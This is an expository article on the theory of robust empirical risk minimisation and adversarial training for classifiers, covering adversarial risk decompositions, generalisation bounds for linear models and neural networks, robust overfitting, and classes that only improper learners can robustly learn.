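# Robust empirical risk minimisation and adversarial training: generalisation guarantees without a model of the data

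## What robust empirical risk minimisation is and what it should guarantee

Robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM) is a way of training a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to each input, so that small deliberate changes to the input do not change the label. It picks the candidate classifier with the smallest average loss on the training examples after an adversary has altered each example as harmfully as a fixed limit allows. Adversarial training is the practical form, which finds these alterations only approximately. Interest in the method grew after researchers found, around 2013, that alterations too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers fail. Many defences followed, and attackers broke a good number of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) judge in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that adversarial training has arguably had the greatest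 practical success of those that remain.

Robust ERM uses the training examples, the candidate classifiers, a loss and the adversary's budget, but no model of the data. The resulting classifier's accuracy on new inputs, attacked or not, still depends heavily on how the data are generated, and most of the theory is about that dependence.

### The objective

An input x is a vector of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) come from an unknown distribution P, and the learner sees only a sample of n independent draws from it. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) fixes a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all linear rules or all neural networks of one architecture, and picks the one with the smallest average loss on the sample. The loss may count mistakes, but minimising that count is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners use a surrogate such as the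 logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the label times the classifier's real-valued score, so it is positive when the score has the right sign.

Robust ERM adds an adversary. Each x has a perturbation set U(x), the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x, and usually this is the ball of radius ε around x in some norm. For images the common choice is the ℓ∞ ball, which lets every pixel value move by at most ε. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, allows any non-empty set. Everything below also assumes that x belongs to its own perturbation set, so that the adversary is free to leave the input alone. The learner then solves

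minimise over h in H: (1/n) Σᵢ max { loss of h at (u, yᵢ) : u in U(xᵢ) }.

Robust empirical risk minimisation uses the worst-case loss on each training example. The adversary can change the input but not the label yᵢ, and because the maximum is inside the average, it can choose a different change for each example. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) explain that the learner first fits a classifier to clean training data, and the adversary then perturbs a test example, knowing both the example and the classifier.

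An example with four points on a line shows how this differs from ordinary ERM. Let −1.2 and −0.3 have the label −1, let 0.4 and 1.5 have the label +1, and let H consist of the rules "answer +1 above t" for all thresholds t. Every t between −0.3 and 0.4 classifies the four points correctly, so ordinary ERM can return any of them. Now suppose an adversary can move each point by up to ε = 0.5. It can move −0.3 up to 0.2 and 0.4 down to −0.1, so no threshold classifies both points correctly under attack, and a threshold between −0.1 and 0.2 misclassifies both. The best any threshold can do is one mistake in four. Robust ERM can therefore return any threshold between −0.7 and −0.1 or between 0.2 and 1.0, since they all achieve this error.

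### Standard, adversarial and boundary risk

The training objective is an average over the sample, but a user cares about fresh examples from P. The standard risk SR(h) is the probability that h misclassifies a fresh, unperturbed x. The adversarial risk AR(h) is the probability that h misclassifies at least one point of U(x). The boundary risk is the difference, BR(h) = AR(h) − SR(h).

The boundary risk has a meaning of its own, which comes out when one splits the event behind AR(h) into two cases. Either h gets x itself wrong, and this already counts because x lies in U(x), or h gets x right and some other point of U(x) wrong. The cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to AR(h). The first has probability SR(h). The second must then have probability BR(h), which is the share of examples that h classifies correctly and that a permitted perturbation can flip. Hence

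AR(h) = SR(h) + BR(h),

and adversarial risk is never below standard risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES on this sum, with one term in the objective for accuracy and a second that pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

Holding the label fixed throughout U(x) is a convention, and it can penalise a correct classifier. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the true label is the parity of some chosen bits. Flipping one chosen bit changes the true label, so with a budget of one flip, the true labelling function has an adversarial risk of 1. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) uses this case to argue for a different definition, which compares the classifier's answer at the perturbed point with the true label of that point. The true function then has zero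 risk, but the learner cannot compute the loss from its sample, which has no labels for the perturbed points. Most of the literature accepts the fixed label because robust ERM needs a loss that depends only on h and on the pairs in the sample. With a fixed label, zero adversarial risk is possible only if the two classes lie at least 2ε apart, as *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out.

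### Finding the worst perturbation

For a linear classifier, which answers with the sign of x·θ for a weight vector θ, the inner maximum has a closed form. Write the perturbed input as x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Its margin is

y (x + δ)·θ = y x·θ + y δ·θ.

The adversary has no influence on y x·θ. The losses in question never increase with the margin, so the largest loss occurs at the smallest margin, and the adversary's task is to make y δ·θ as small as possible. The dual norm ‖θ‖* is by definition the largest value of δ·θ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Over the ball of radius ε the largest value is therefore ε‖θ‖*. The ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, so the smallest value is −ε‖θ‖*, for either label. The worst-case loss at (x, y) is thus

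ℓ( y x·θ − ε‖θ‖* ).

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. For y = +1, an ℓ2 adversary moves the input by ε in the direction opposite to the weight vector, while an ℓ∞ adversary moves each coordinate by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Take θ = (3, 4), x = (1, −0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The clean margin is 3 − 2 = 1, and the logistic loss is 0.313. The ℓ2 adversary subtracts ε‖θ‖₂ = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.474. The ℓ∞ adversary subtracts ε‖θ‖₁ = 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.554.

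A linear classifier therefore makes a mistake somewhere in U(x) exactly when y x·θ ≤ ε‖θ‖*, meaning that x lies on the wrong side of the boundary or within ε of it. With the logistic loss, the training problem is also convex in θ, so a solver can find the exact robust empirical risk minimiser. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) developed fast solvers for this problem in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They also observe that ℓ2 perturbations act on linear models much like ridge regression, and ℓ∞ perturbations like the Lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero.

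There is no such formula for neural networks, because the loss as a function of the input has many local maxima. Early forms of adversarial training took a single step, moving each input coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. For a linear model under ℓ∞ perturbations, this step gives the exact worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in its present form. It stated the minimum over maxima as the goal of training and searched for the inner maximum with projected gradient steps. The search repeatedly takes a short step along the sign of the gradient and moves the result back into the perturbation set if it has left it. The trainer then updates the network's weights on the perturbed inputs instead of the original ones.

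Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but conceded that isolated maxima with much larger values could still exist. The loss the search finds cannot exceed the true maximum, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the robust ERM objective. Theorems about robust ERM usually assume the exact maximum, which can be computed for linear classifiers. For networks it is only approximated in practice, so these theorems do not exactly describe how networks are trained.

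### An example with exact numbers

Let both labels be equally likely, and let x follow the normal distribution N(+1, 1) when y = +1 and N(−1, 1) when y = −1. The classifier answers +1 above the threshold 0, and ε = 0.5. In both classes the product yx follows N(1, 1). The classifier errs on a clean input when yx ≤ 0, and an adversary can make it err when yx ≤ 0.5. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

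- standard risk = Φ(−1) = 0.159,
- adversarial risk = Φ(−0.5) = 0.309,
- boundary risk = 0.309 − 0.159 = 0.150.

Nearly half of the adversarial risk comes from inputs that the rule gets right when nobody interferes.

No other classifier has a lower adversarial risk here. An adversary can ignore the classifier and move every +1 example down by 0.5 and every −1 example up by 0.5. The classes then become N(0.5, 1) and N(−0.5, 1), and the smallest error any classifier can reach on them is Φ(−0.5), again 0.309. An adversary that takes the classifier into account can do at least as much harm. With ε = 1, shifting the examples by 1 in the same way makes the two classes coincide, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.5, and a constant classifier, which ignores its input, attains it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme case,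 in which the perturbation set is the whole space and a constant function minimises the adversarial risk.

Now suppose that the four training points from before came from this distribution, and that robust ERM returned t = −0.2. Under attack, this threshold makes one mistake on the four points, so its adversarial risk on the sample is 0.250. On the population, its adversarial risk is the average of Φ(−0.7) and Φ(−0.3), which is 0.312, and its standard risk is 0.163. The adversarial risk is close to the best possible, but this is partly luck, because the threshold 0.9 does equally well on the sample and has an adversarial risk of 0.368 on the population. Robust ERM could not have returned the threshold 0, which is the best one for the population, because it makes two mistakes under attack on these four points.

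### Four guarantees

The claim that robust ERM "works" or "generalises" can mean at least four things. The right-hand column gives each quantity's value for the threshold −0.2.

| Guarantee | Quantity that is small | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small robust generalisation gap | Adversarial loss on the population minus adversarial loss on the sample | 0.062 |
| Small excess adversarial risk within the class | AR(h) minus the smallest adversarial risk in H | 0.003 |
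| Small excess adversarial risk over all classifiers | AR(h) minus the smallest adversarial risk of any classifier | 0.003 |
| Small boundary risk | AR(h) minus SR(h) | 0.149 |

The robust generalisation gap gets the most attention in experiments, because it can be very large. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a network that kept about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and 47% on test images. But a network with 47% on both would have no gap and would be no better on new images. A more extreme case is the normal example with the rule reversed, so that it answers −1 above 0. Its standard risk is 0.841 and its adversarial risk 0.933, and on a sample of 10,000 points its adversarial error would also be within about a percentage point of 0.933. A small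 gap means that the training error under attack is close to the adversarial risk, but the training error must also be low to show that the rule is robust.

Excess risk within the class compares the learner with the best classifier in H, which may itself have high risk. In one example, the four points (±1, ±1) each have probability 1/4, each point's label is the sign of the product of its coordinates, and the adversary uses ℓ2 perturbations with ε = 0.5. No line separates the two labels, so every linear classifier gets at least one point wrong. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 gets exactly one wrong and is more than 0.7 away from all four, so its adversarial risk is 0.25 and its excess risk within the linear class is zero. The classifier that predicts the sign of x₁x₂ has zero adversarial risk on the same data. A guarantee of small excess risk is useful when H contains a classifier that is both accurate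 and robust, though for some classes robust ERM does not satisfy the guarantee even then.

Comparing with all classifiers removes the dependence on H. The benchmark is then the adversarial Bayes risk, which *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) defines as the infimum of the adversarial risk over all measurable sets, where each set represents the classifier that answers +1 on it. A classifier with zero excess risk over this benchmark is as robust as the distribution permits, but it need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the label alternates between strips of width ε. The rule that follows the strips has a standard risk of 0 but an adversarial risk of 1, because the adversary can move every point into a strip with the other label. A constant rule has a standard risk and an adversarial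 risk of 1/2, and no classifier can have a lower adversarial risk here. This combination of distribution and attack radius therefore makes a classifier that has learned nothing about the labels optimal under attack.

Small boundary risk is the easiest of the four to obtain and to overrate. A constant classifier has zero boundary risk for every distribution and every radius, because no perturbation can change its prediction, but with balanced classes it is wrong half the time. Since AR = SR + BR, a bound on the boundary risk gives a bound on the adversarial risk only if a separate argument controls the standard risk. This limitation applies to the theorem of Javanmard and Mehrabi on data in a low-dimensional subspace, whose conclusion concerns only the boundary risk.

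### Ignoring structure

Real data often have structure that a statistician would want to exploit. A few hidden factors may generate all d coordinates, only a handful of coordinates may bear on the label, or the coordinates may have a known covariance. A structure-aware estimator is given this structure or estimates it in a separate step. A structure-agnostic learner does neither. Robust ERM is structure-agnostic because its objective has no term for a subspace or a covariance matrix. In the model Javanmard and Mehrabi study, the classifier with the smallest standard risk depends explicitly on the map from the hidden factors to the observed coordinates, whereas robust ERM fits a weight vector to the observed coordinates without using that map.

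The learner's performance still depends on the distribution P. P produces the training points, and so shapes the weight vector that fits them. It also defines success, as Javanmard and Mehrabi remark, since the standard and adversarial risks are both averages over P. If the two normal classes in the example are moved to means of +3 and −3, with the threshold still at 0 and ε at 0.5, the standard risk falls from 0.159 to 0.001, the adversarial risk from 0.309 to 0.006 and the boundary risk from 0.150 to 0.005, although the classifier is the same function. A guarantee that holds for every distribution, the kind that Hanneke and Shaeiri study, ensures a risk close to the best in H but doesn't give the value of that best risk. Finding out whether it is 0.309 or 0.006 requires an assumption about P, which is part of the analysis of the learner and not of the learner itself.

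## When low robust loss in training carries over to new data

Robust ERM uses only the training loss, so a guarantee for it has to relate that loss to the population loss. This is easy for a single classifier fixed before the sample is drawn. Its adversarial losses on the n training points are then independent, and each has the population loss as its mean. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality their average is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the population loss with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 0.006.

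But robust ERM chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, precisely because it has a low robust loss on those points. In the four-point example, the thresholds −0.2 and 0.9 did equally well on the sample, but the gap between sample and population loss was 0.062 for the first and 0.118 for the second. The standard remedy is to require the two losses to be close for every classifier in the class at once, which is called uniform convergence.

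### From uniform convergence to a guarantee

Write A(h) for the adversarial loss of h on the population and Aₙ(h) for its average on the sample. Suppose that the two differ by at most η for every h in H. Let ĥ be the classifier that robust ERM returns and h* the best one in H for the population. Then

A(ĥ) ≤ Aₙ(ĥ) + η ≤ Aₙ(h*) + η ≤ A(h*) + 2η.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ minimises the sample loss. So the adversarial loss of ĥ exceeds the best achievable in the class by at most 2η, for any distribution and any perturbation sets. The difficulty is showing that η is small, because for some quite simple classes it does not shrink as the sample grows.

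Rademacher complexity is the usual tool for bounding η. It measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each training point zᵢ, look for the function in the class whose values agree best with the signs, and average over all the signs:

Rad(F) = (1/n) E[ max over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

A class with a single function scores zero, because the signs average out. A class that can produce any pattern of 0s and 1s on the sample scores 1/2, however large n is. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound that Yin and colleagues use holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all h in H simultaneously:

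A(h) ≤ Aₙ(h) + 2 Rad(adversarial losses of H) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is 0.018 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, so the bound is useful only if the complexity is small. If the loss changes by no more than the margin does, the complexity of the losses is at most that of the worst-case margins. For linear classifiers, the worst-case margins have a closed form.

### Linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack

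Take all weight vectors θ with ‖θ‖ₚ ≤ W. Under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, the worst-case margin at (xᵢ, yᵢ) is yᵢ xᵢ·θ − ε‖θ‖₁. Putting this into the definition and collecting terms gives

Rad(worst-case margins) = (1/n) E[ max over θ of ( θ·u − v‖θ‖₁ ) ], where u = Σᵢ σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ and v = ε Σᵢ σᵢ.

With θ·u alone, this would be the ordinary complexity of the linear class. The adversary adds the term −v‖θ‖₁. The penalty ε‖θ‖₁ is the same at every training point, so the random signs multiplying it add up to a sum with mean zero and typical size √n. When that sum is negative, −v‖θ‖₁ is positive, and the class can fit the noise better with a larger ‖θ‖₁.

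The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, and the average of |v| is at most ε√n. The adversary therefore adds at most ε/√n times the largest ‖θ‖₁ in the class. That largest value occurs when all the weights have the same size, and it equals W d^(1 − 1/p). Hence

Rad(worst-case margins) ≤ Rad(ordinary margins) + ε W d^(1 − 1/p) / √n.

For p = 2 the extra term grows as √d. For p = 1 the exponent is zero, so the term does not depend on d. This is because the constraint then limits the same norm that determines the attack's effect.

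A sharper proof could not remove the √d from the complexity. Reversing all the signs leaves their distribution unchanged, so we can average each maximum with the maximum for the reversed signs, which becomes the maximum of θ·u + v‖θ‖₁ after replacing θ by −θ. The two maxima add up to at least the maximum of 2θ·u, so the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary one. In one of the two maxima, ‖θ‖₁ has coefficient +|v|. Taking a vector with equal-sized weights shows that this maximum is at least |v| W d^(1 − 1/p), and the other is at least zero. The extra term is therefore also a lower bound, up to a constant factor.

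CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 colour values, and the common budget is ε = 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Constraint on the weights | Largest ‖θ‖₁ | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| ‖θ‖₁ ≤ W | W | 0.00014 W |
| ‖θ‖₂ ≤ W | 55.4 W | 0.0078 W |
| Every weight at most W in size | 3,072 W | 0.43 W |

The attack's 0.0078 W should be compared with the ordinary complexity, which under the ℓ2 constraint is at most W/√n times the root-mean-square length of the images. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, that length is 27.7 and the ordinary term is 0.124 W, so the attack adds about 6% to it. The ordinary term also grows with √d, because the length of an image does, so the ratio of the two terms is ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value for any d. The attack has a much larger effect on the loss itself. It can reduce the margin of a unit weight vector with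 equal-sized entries by 1.74, while the extra complexity is only 1.74 divided by √n. The dimension term therefore seems a weak explanation of a large robust generalisation gap for images. It matters more when d grows while the length of the inputs does not.

Yin and colleagues tested that second situation. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and rescaled the pixel values so that every image kept its ℓ2 length. The gap widened with the number of pixels. But the rescaling halves each pixel value when the number of pixels quadruples, and ε stayed the same, so the attack also became stronger relative to the image. In further runs, a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights narrowed the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network.

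The table overstates the advantage of the ℓ1 constraint, which allows far fewer classifiers than the ℓ2 constraint at the same W. For the ℓ1 constraint to allow a vector with ℓ2 length 1 and equal-sized weights, W must be 55.4, which brings the extra term back to 0.0078. The ℓ1 constraint helps when a classifier with a few large weights is accurate and robust. Whether one exists depends on the distribution, which is unknown in robust ERM.

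### Other norms, and a result without norms

The same mismatch between two norms decides the matter for other attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, allowed perturbations in any ℓr norm and found an extra term of at most

ε W max( d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 ) / (2√n),

with a lower bound of the same order. The factor 1/2 appears because the class profits from the penalty only when v is negative. There is no dependence on d if 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. An ℓ2 attack on a classifier with an ℓ2 constraint meets this condition, and so does an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ1 constraint. They read the result as advice on regularisation: penalise the weights in the dual norm of the attack, or in an ℓp norm with a smaller p.

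Another approach drops the constraint on the weights and counts patterns of errors. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extends this definition to attacks by replacing each classifier with a corrupted version. The corrupted version outputs the classifier's label at a point if that label is the same across the whole perturbation set, and otherwise outputs a third symbol that always counts as wrong. The adversarial VC dimension D is the size of the largest labelled sample on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, robust ERM comes within α of the best adversarial risk in the class once the sample size reaches a constant times (D log(D/α) +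 log(1/δ))/α².

For halfspaces, meaning linear rules with an offset b, the ordinary VC dimension is d + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that it stays d + 1 under attack when the perturbation set is a norm ball. To see why it cannot rise, let mᵢ = yᵢ(xᵢ·θ − b) be the clean margins of any d + 2 labelled points. These margins depend linearly on the d + 1 numbers in θ and b, so there are coefficients λᵢ, not all zero, with Σ λᵢmᵢ = 0 for every halfspace. We can choose their overall sign so that Σ λᵢ ≥ 0. Suppose some halfspace is robustly right exactly where λᵢ > 0. Then mᵢ > t at those points and mᵢ ≤ t at all others, where t = ε‖θ‖*. This gives Σ λᵢmᵢ > t Σ λᵢ ≥ 0, which contradicts Σ λᵢmᵢ = 0. No halfspace produces this pattern, so D is at most d + 1.

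An adversary of this kind therefore doesn't raise the standard bound on the number of examples that halfspaces need in the worst case over distributions. This is compatible with the √d dependence that Yin and colleagues found. A VC bound for halfspaces grows with the number of coordinates whether or not there is an attack. With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the quantity √(D/n) that sets its scale is already 0.25, before constants and logarithms. Norm-based bounds can be much smaller, so an increase caused by the attack is visible in them. Yin and colleagues remark that the halfspace result does not explain why robust generalisation is hard in practice. The result also does not extend to all classes, because Cullina and colleagues constructed some whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one.

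### Bounds for neural networks

Proofs for networks usually use covering numbers. A covering number is how many functions are needed so that every function in the class is close to one of them on the training inputs. An attack changes the inputs differently for each network, so the usual count does not apply. Early work avoided this problem by bounding a surrogate that is never below the adversarial loss. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gave what it describes as the first bound for deep networks on the adversarial loss itself. Xiao and Sun (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, then introduced a type of cover that accounts for the changing inputs, and used it to match the best-known bounds for training without an adversary.

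Matching those bounds is a modest achievement numerically. Yin and colleagues quote an ordinary bound of this family in which the constant and the logarithms alone multiply to about 2,450 for n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

Other proofs add random noise to the weights and measure how much of it the network tolerates, an approach called PAC-Bayes. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, state the bound of this kind from which they start, and credit it to Xiao and co-workers. It covers a fully connected network with L weight matrices M₁, …, M_L and m units per layer, inputs of length at most B, and an ℓ2 attack of radius ε. For any margin γ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

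adversarial risk ≤ share of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ + O( √( [ (B + ε)² L² m ln(Lm) Φ + ln(Ln/δ) ] / (γ²n) ) ),

where Φ = (Π ‖M_l‖²) · Σ ( ‖M_l‖_F² / ‖M_l‖² ).

The spectral norm ‖M_l‖ is the largest factor by which layer l can lengthen a vector, so the product limits how much the network can amplify a perturbation. ‖M_l‖_F² is the sum of the squared weights. Its ratio to ‖M_l‖² is at least 1 and roughly counts the directions the layer uses. A larger margin γ shrinks the root but makes more training examples count as errors. The corresponding bound without an adversary has B in place of B + ε. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has radius 1.74, so for images of length 27.7 the attack again adds about 6%.

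The margin of a network of this form cannot exceed √2 · B · Π‖M_l‖, and if γ is larger than that, every training example counts as an error. For any useful γ, the expression under the root is therefore at least L³ m ln(Lm)/(2n), whatever weights training finds. With 512 units per layer, n = 50,000 and the hidden constant set to 1, the root is 1.0 for three layers and 6.6 for ten, and a bound on a probability is uninformative once it reaches 1. Even in this best case, the ten-layer network would need about 220 million images to bring the root down to 0.1.

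So the bound is uninformative for networks of the size people train, and Awasthi and colleagues' 2020 complaint that existing bounds were "too loose and vacuous in many settings" still applies to it. It is useful for choosing which properties of the weights to control. For example, Jin and colleagues derive a version that accounts for correlations between weights and turn it into a training penalty.

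Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, finds it implausible that such bounds grow with depth and width, because a network's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can amplify a change of input, already limits what an adversary can do. Chu's bound on the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity does not depend on depth, width or the diameter of the data. This would reduce the part of the overall bound due to the adversary, but it leaves the ordinary complexity unchanged.

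### The measured gap and robust overfitting

The proofs are not the only source of looseness. The CIFAR-10 network with about 96% robust accuracy in training and 47% in test has a gap of 49 percentage points, far more than networks show without attacks. Any valid bound on the gap that holds for a whole class containing this network must therefore be at least 0.49 on that sample. Uniform convergence in a useful sense simply did not happen there, and no cleverer proof could show that it did. (Gradient attacks produced both figures, so the true adversarial errors can only be larger.)

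Those figures come from the first years of adversarial training. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter studied how such gaps develop during training. Typically the adversarial loss on held-out images falls for a while and then rises, while the loss on the training images keeps falling, a problem now known as robust overfitting. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) still describes robust training as often having a larger gap than standard training. Uniform convergence is of little help here because it gives the same bound for every member of the class, regardless of how long training ran.

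Stability analysis does take it into account. Replace one training example, run the same training again and compare the two final weight vectors. If they differ by at most η′ on average and the loss changes by at most a factor K times the change in the weights, the expected gap is at most Kη′. Gradient descent on a smooth convex loss does well by this criterion, because with a small enough step size a step on the same example never drives two weight vectors further apart. The adversarial loss lacks this property. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to another place, so the gradients at two nearly equal weight vectors can differ by an amount proportional to ε. Each step can then add to the separation. After T steps of size μ on n examples, Hosseini and colleagues bound the gap by

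2KμT ( cε + K/n ),

where c measures how fast the gradient changes with the input. (Their theorem is about several machines that average their weights with their neighbours', and n is the total number of examples.) The bound grows with the radius and with the length of training, which fits robust overfitting and speaks for stopping early.

For linear classifiers, more data closes the gap, even though the term with ε does not shrink as n grows. After T steps the weights are at most KμT from where they started, so the bound of Yin and colleagues applies with W of about that size, and it falls as 1/√n. In the linear case, at least, the constant term must therefore come from the method of proof. Hosseini and colleagues tested their prediction with logistic regression on only 100 examples in 200 dimensions, and the gap did increase with both ε and T. Their theorem requires a convex loss, which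 excludes neural networks, so it is only an analogy for the networks in which people observe robust overfitting.

### The distance between sample and population

The bounds so far depend on the class or the training algorithm, but a newer one, from Kim and Kwon (2026), *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, depends on the data. It requires only that the classifier be measurable, and it replaces the adversary's fixed radius with a penalty. The adversary may move an input any distance, but the penalty rises smoothly with the distance, for example as (distance/ε)^s for some s > 1. As s grows, the penalty approaches the usual rule, which allows moves within ε without penalty and forbids moves beyond it.

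Let f̂ be an optimal classifier against this adversary on the sample. Kim and Kwon show that its excess risk over all classifiers on the population is at most

2 max(2, C) · W₁(sample, population),

where C depends on the price. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance by which one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other, with an additional charge of 1 for changing a label. The proof works because the smooth price makes the relevant functions of the data Lipschitz, with a limit on how fast they can vary. The average of such a function can differ between sample and population by at most its Lipschitz constant times W₁. The class can be unlimited, since the price alone supplies the regularity that a restriction on H would otherwise have to provide.

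How fast W₁ shrinks depends on the dimension. For data in d ≥ 3 dimensions with a finite third moment, the expected excess risk falls as n^(−1/d). With d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, this factor is 0.996, so 50,000 images are hardly better than one. (Chu's generalisation bound has the same weakness, as it replaces the usual 1/√n by n^(−1/d).)

The rate improves when the data have low intrinsic dimension. For data in a bounded region, Kim and Kwon replace d with any k that exceeds both 2 and the upper Wasserstein dimension of the distribution. For data spread over a smooth surface, that dimension is roughly the dimension of the surface. At k = 10 the factor n^(−1/k) is 0.34, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much data, compared with 2^3072 times as much at the full dimension. The learner minimises the same objective as before and does not need to know k or the surface.

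The guarantee is still vacuous in absolute terms at any realistic sample size. For k = 10 and data of diameter 1, the constants in front of n^(−1/k) come to more than 2,200, so the bound falls below 1 only with more than 10^33 examples. The guarantee also doesn't cover an adversary with a fixed radius. Kim and Kwon show why with three points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 1/3 and its own label. An adversary that can move points by up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm can move all three to the origin, where no classifier can do better than guess, so the best possible adversarial risk is 2/3. If the third point is shifted to the left by any amount, the adversary can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the best risk drops to 1/3. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is a third of the shift and can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed multiple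 of it can bound the change in the best risk.

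## Classes on which robust ERM fails, and learners that succeed

Uniform convergence is enough for robust ERM to work, but a learner might succeed without it. In ordinary learning this distinction hardly matters, because ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension and no learner can learn the others. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proved that under attack, robust ERM fails on some classes of VC dimension one, however large the sample is, but a different learner that uses robust ERM as a subroutine can learn them.

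### Robust PAC learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Fix a class H and perturbation sets U. A learner robustly PAC-learns H if for every target error α and every failure probability δ there is a sample size n such that, for every distribution P, its output ĥ satisfies

AR(ĥ) ≤ (smallest adversarial risk in H) + α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on H and U but not on P. In the realisable case, the guarantee has to hold only for those P on which some classifier in H has zero adversarial risk. A proper learner must output a member of H, as robust ERM does, whereas an improper learner may output anything. The failures below all occur in the realisable case, which is the easier one. Robust ERM then always reaches zero training error under attack, and its classifier can still be bad.

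### A class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn

In one example, the points 0, 10 and 20 on a line all have the label +1, and the adversary can move each by up to 1. The class has three classifiers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. Each outputs −1 at a single input, called its hole, and +1 everywhere else. The holes are at 0.5, 10.5 and 20.5 respectively. Every classifier labels all three clean points correctly, but each fails under attack at exactly one of them. The VC dimension is one, because no classifier outputs −1 at two inputs, so no pair of inputs can receive all four labellings.

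Let P be uniform on two of the three points. Only the classifier whose hole lies near the point that P leaves out has zero adversarial risk. Suppose the learner sees a single example, the point 0. It can rule out h₁, but h₂ and h₃ fit the example equally well. One of them has adversarial risk 0 and the other 1/2, depending on whether the second point of P is 10 or 20. If both cases are equally likely, the learner's expected risk is 1/4 whichever it picks.

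A second or third example would usually reveal the answer, so the construction must grow with the sample size. For n examples, Montasser and colleagues use 3n points with disjoint balls around them. For every set T of n points, the class contains one classifier h_T with one hole in the ball of each point in T, and no two classifiers share a hole. When n = 2, there are 6 points and 15 classifiers with two holes each, so every ball contains five holes. The VC dimension is still one because two holes of the same classifier always receive the same label, and two holes of different classifiers never both receive −1.

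P is uniform on the 2n points outside some T that the learner does not know. If the sample contains k distinct points, where k is at most n, each of the 3n − k unseen points is in the support of P with probability (2n − k)/(3n − k), which is at least 1/2. The learner's classifier has n holes. Even if none of them is at a sample point, on average at least n/2 of them fall on the 2n points in the support of P, so the expected adversarial risk is at least 1/4.

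The learner's expected adversarial risk is at least 1/4 on average over the possible distributions, so it is at least 1/4 for at least one of them. For that distribution, let p be the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8. The risk is never above 1, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7. The learner's classifier therefore has an adversarial risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though the class contains a perfect classifier.

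So far each n has its own class. Montasser and colleagues combine these classes into one by placing the points for different n far apart. The classifiers built for one n output −1 on the points built for every other n, which makes them useless there. The union still has VC dimension one, and no sample size is enough for any proper learner.

The theorem applies to all proper learners, including robust ERM. If we add the constant classifier +1 to the small class of h₁, h₂ and h₃, a proper learner can return it and be right everywhere. Robust ERM may still return h₂ after seeing the point 0, since h₂ also has zero training error. For *every* proper learner to fail, H must therefore exclude the constant classifier.

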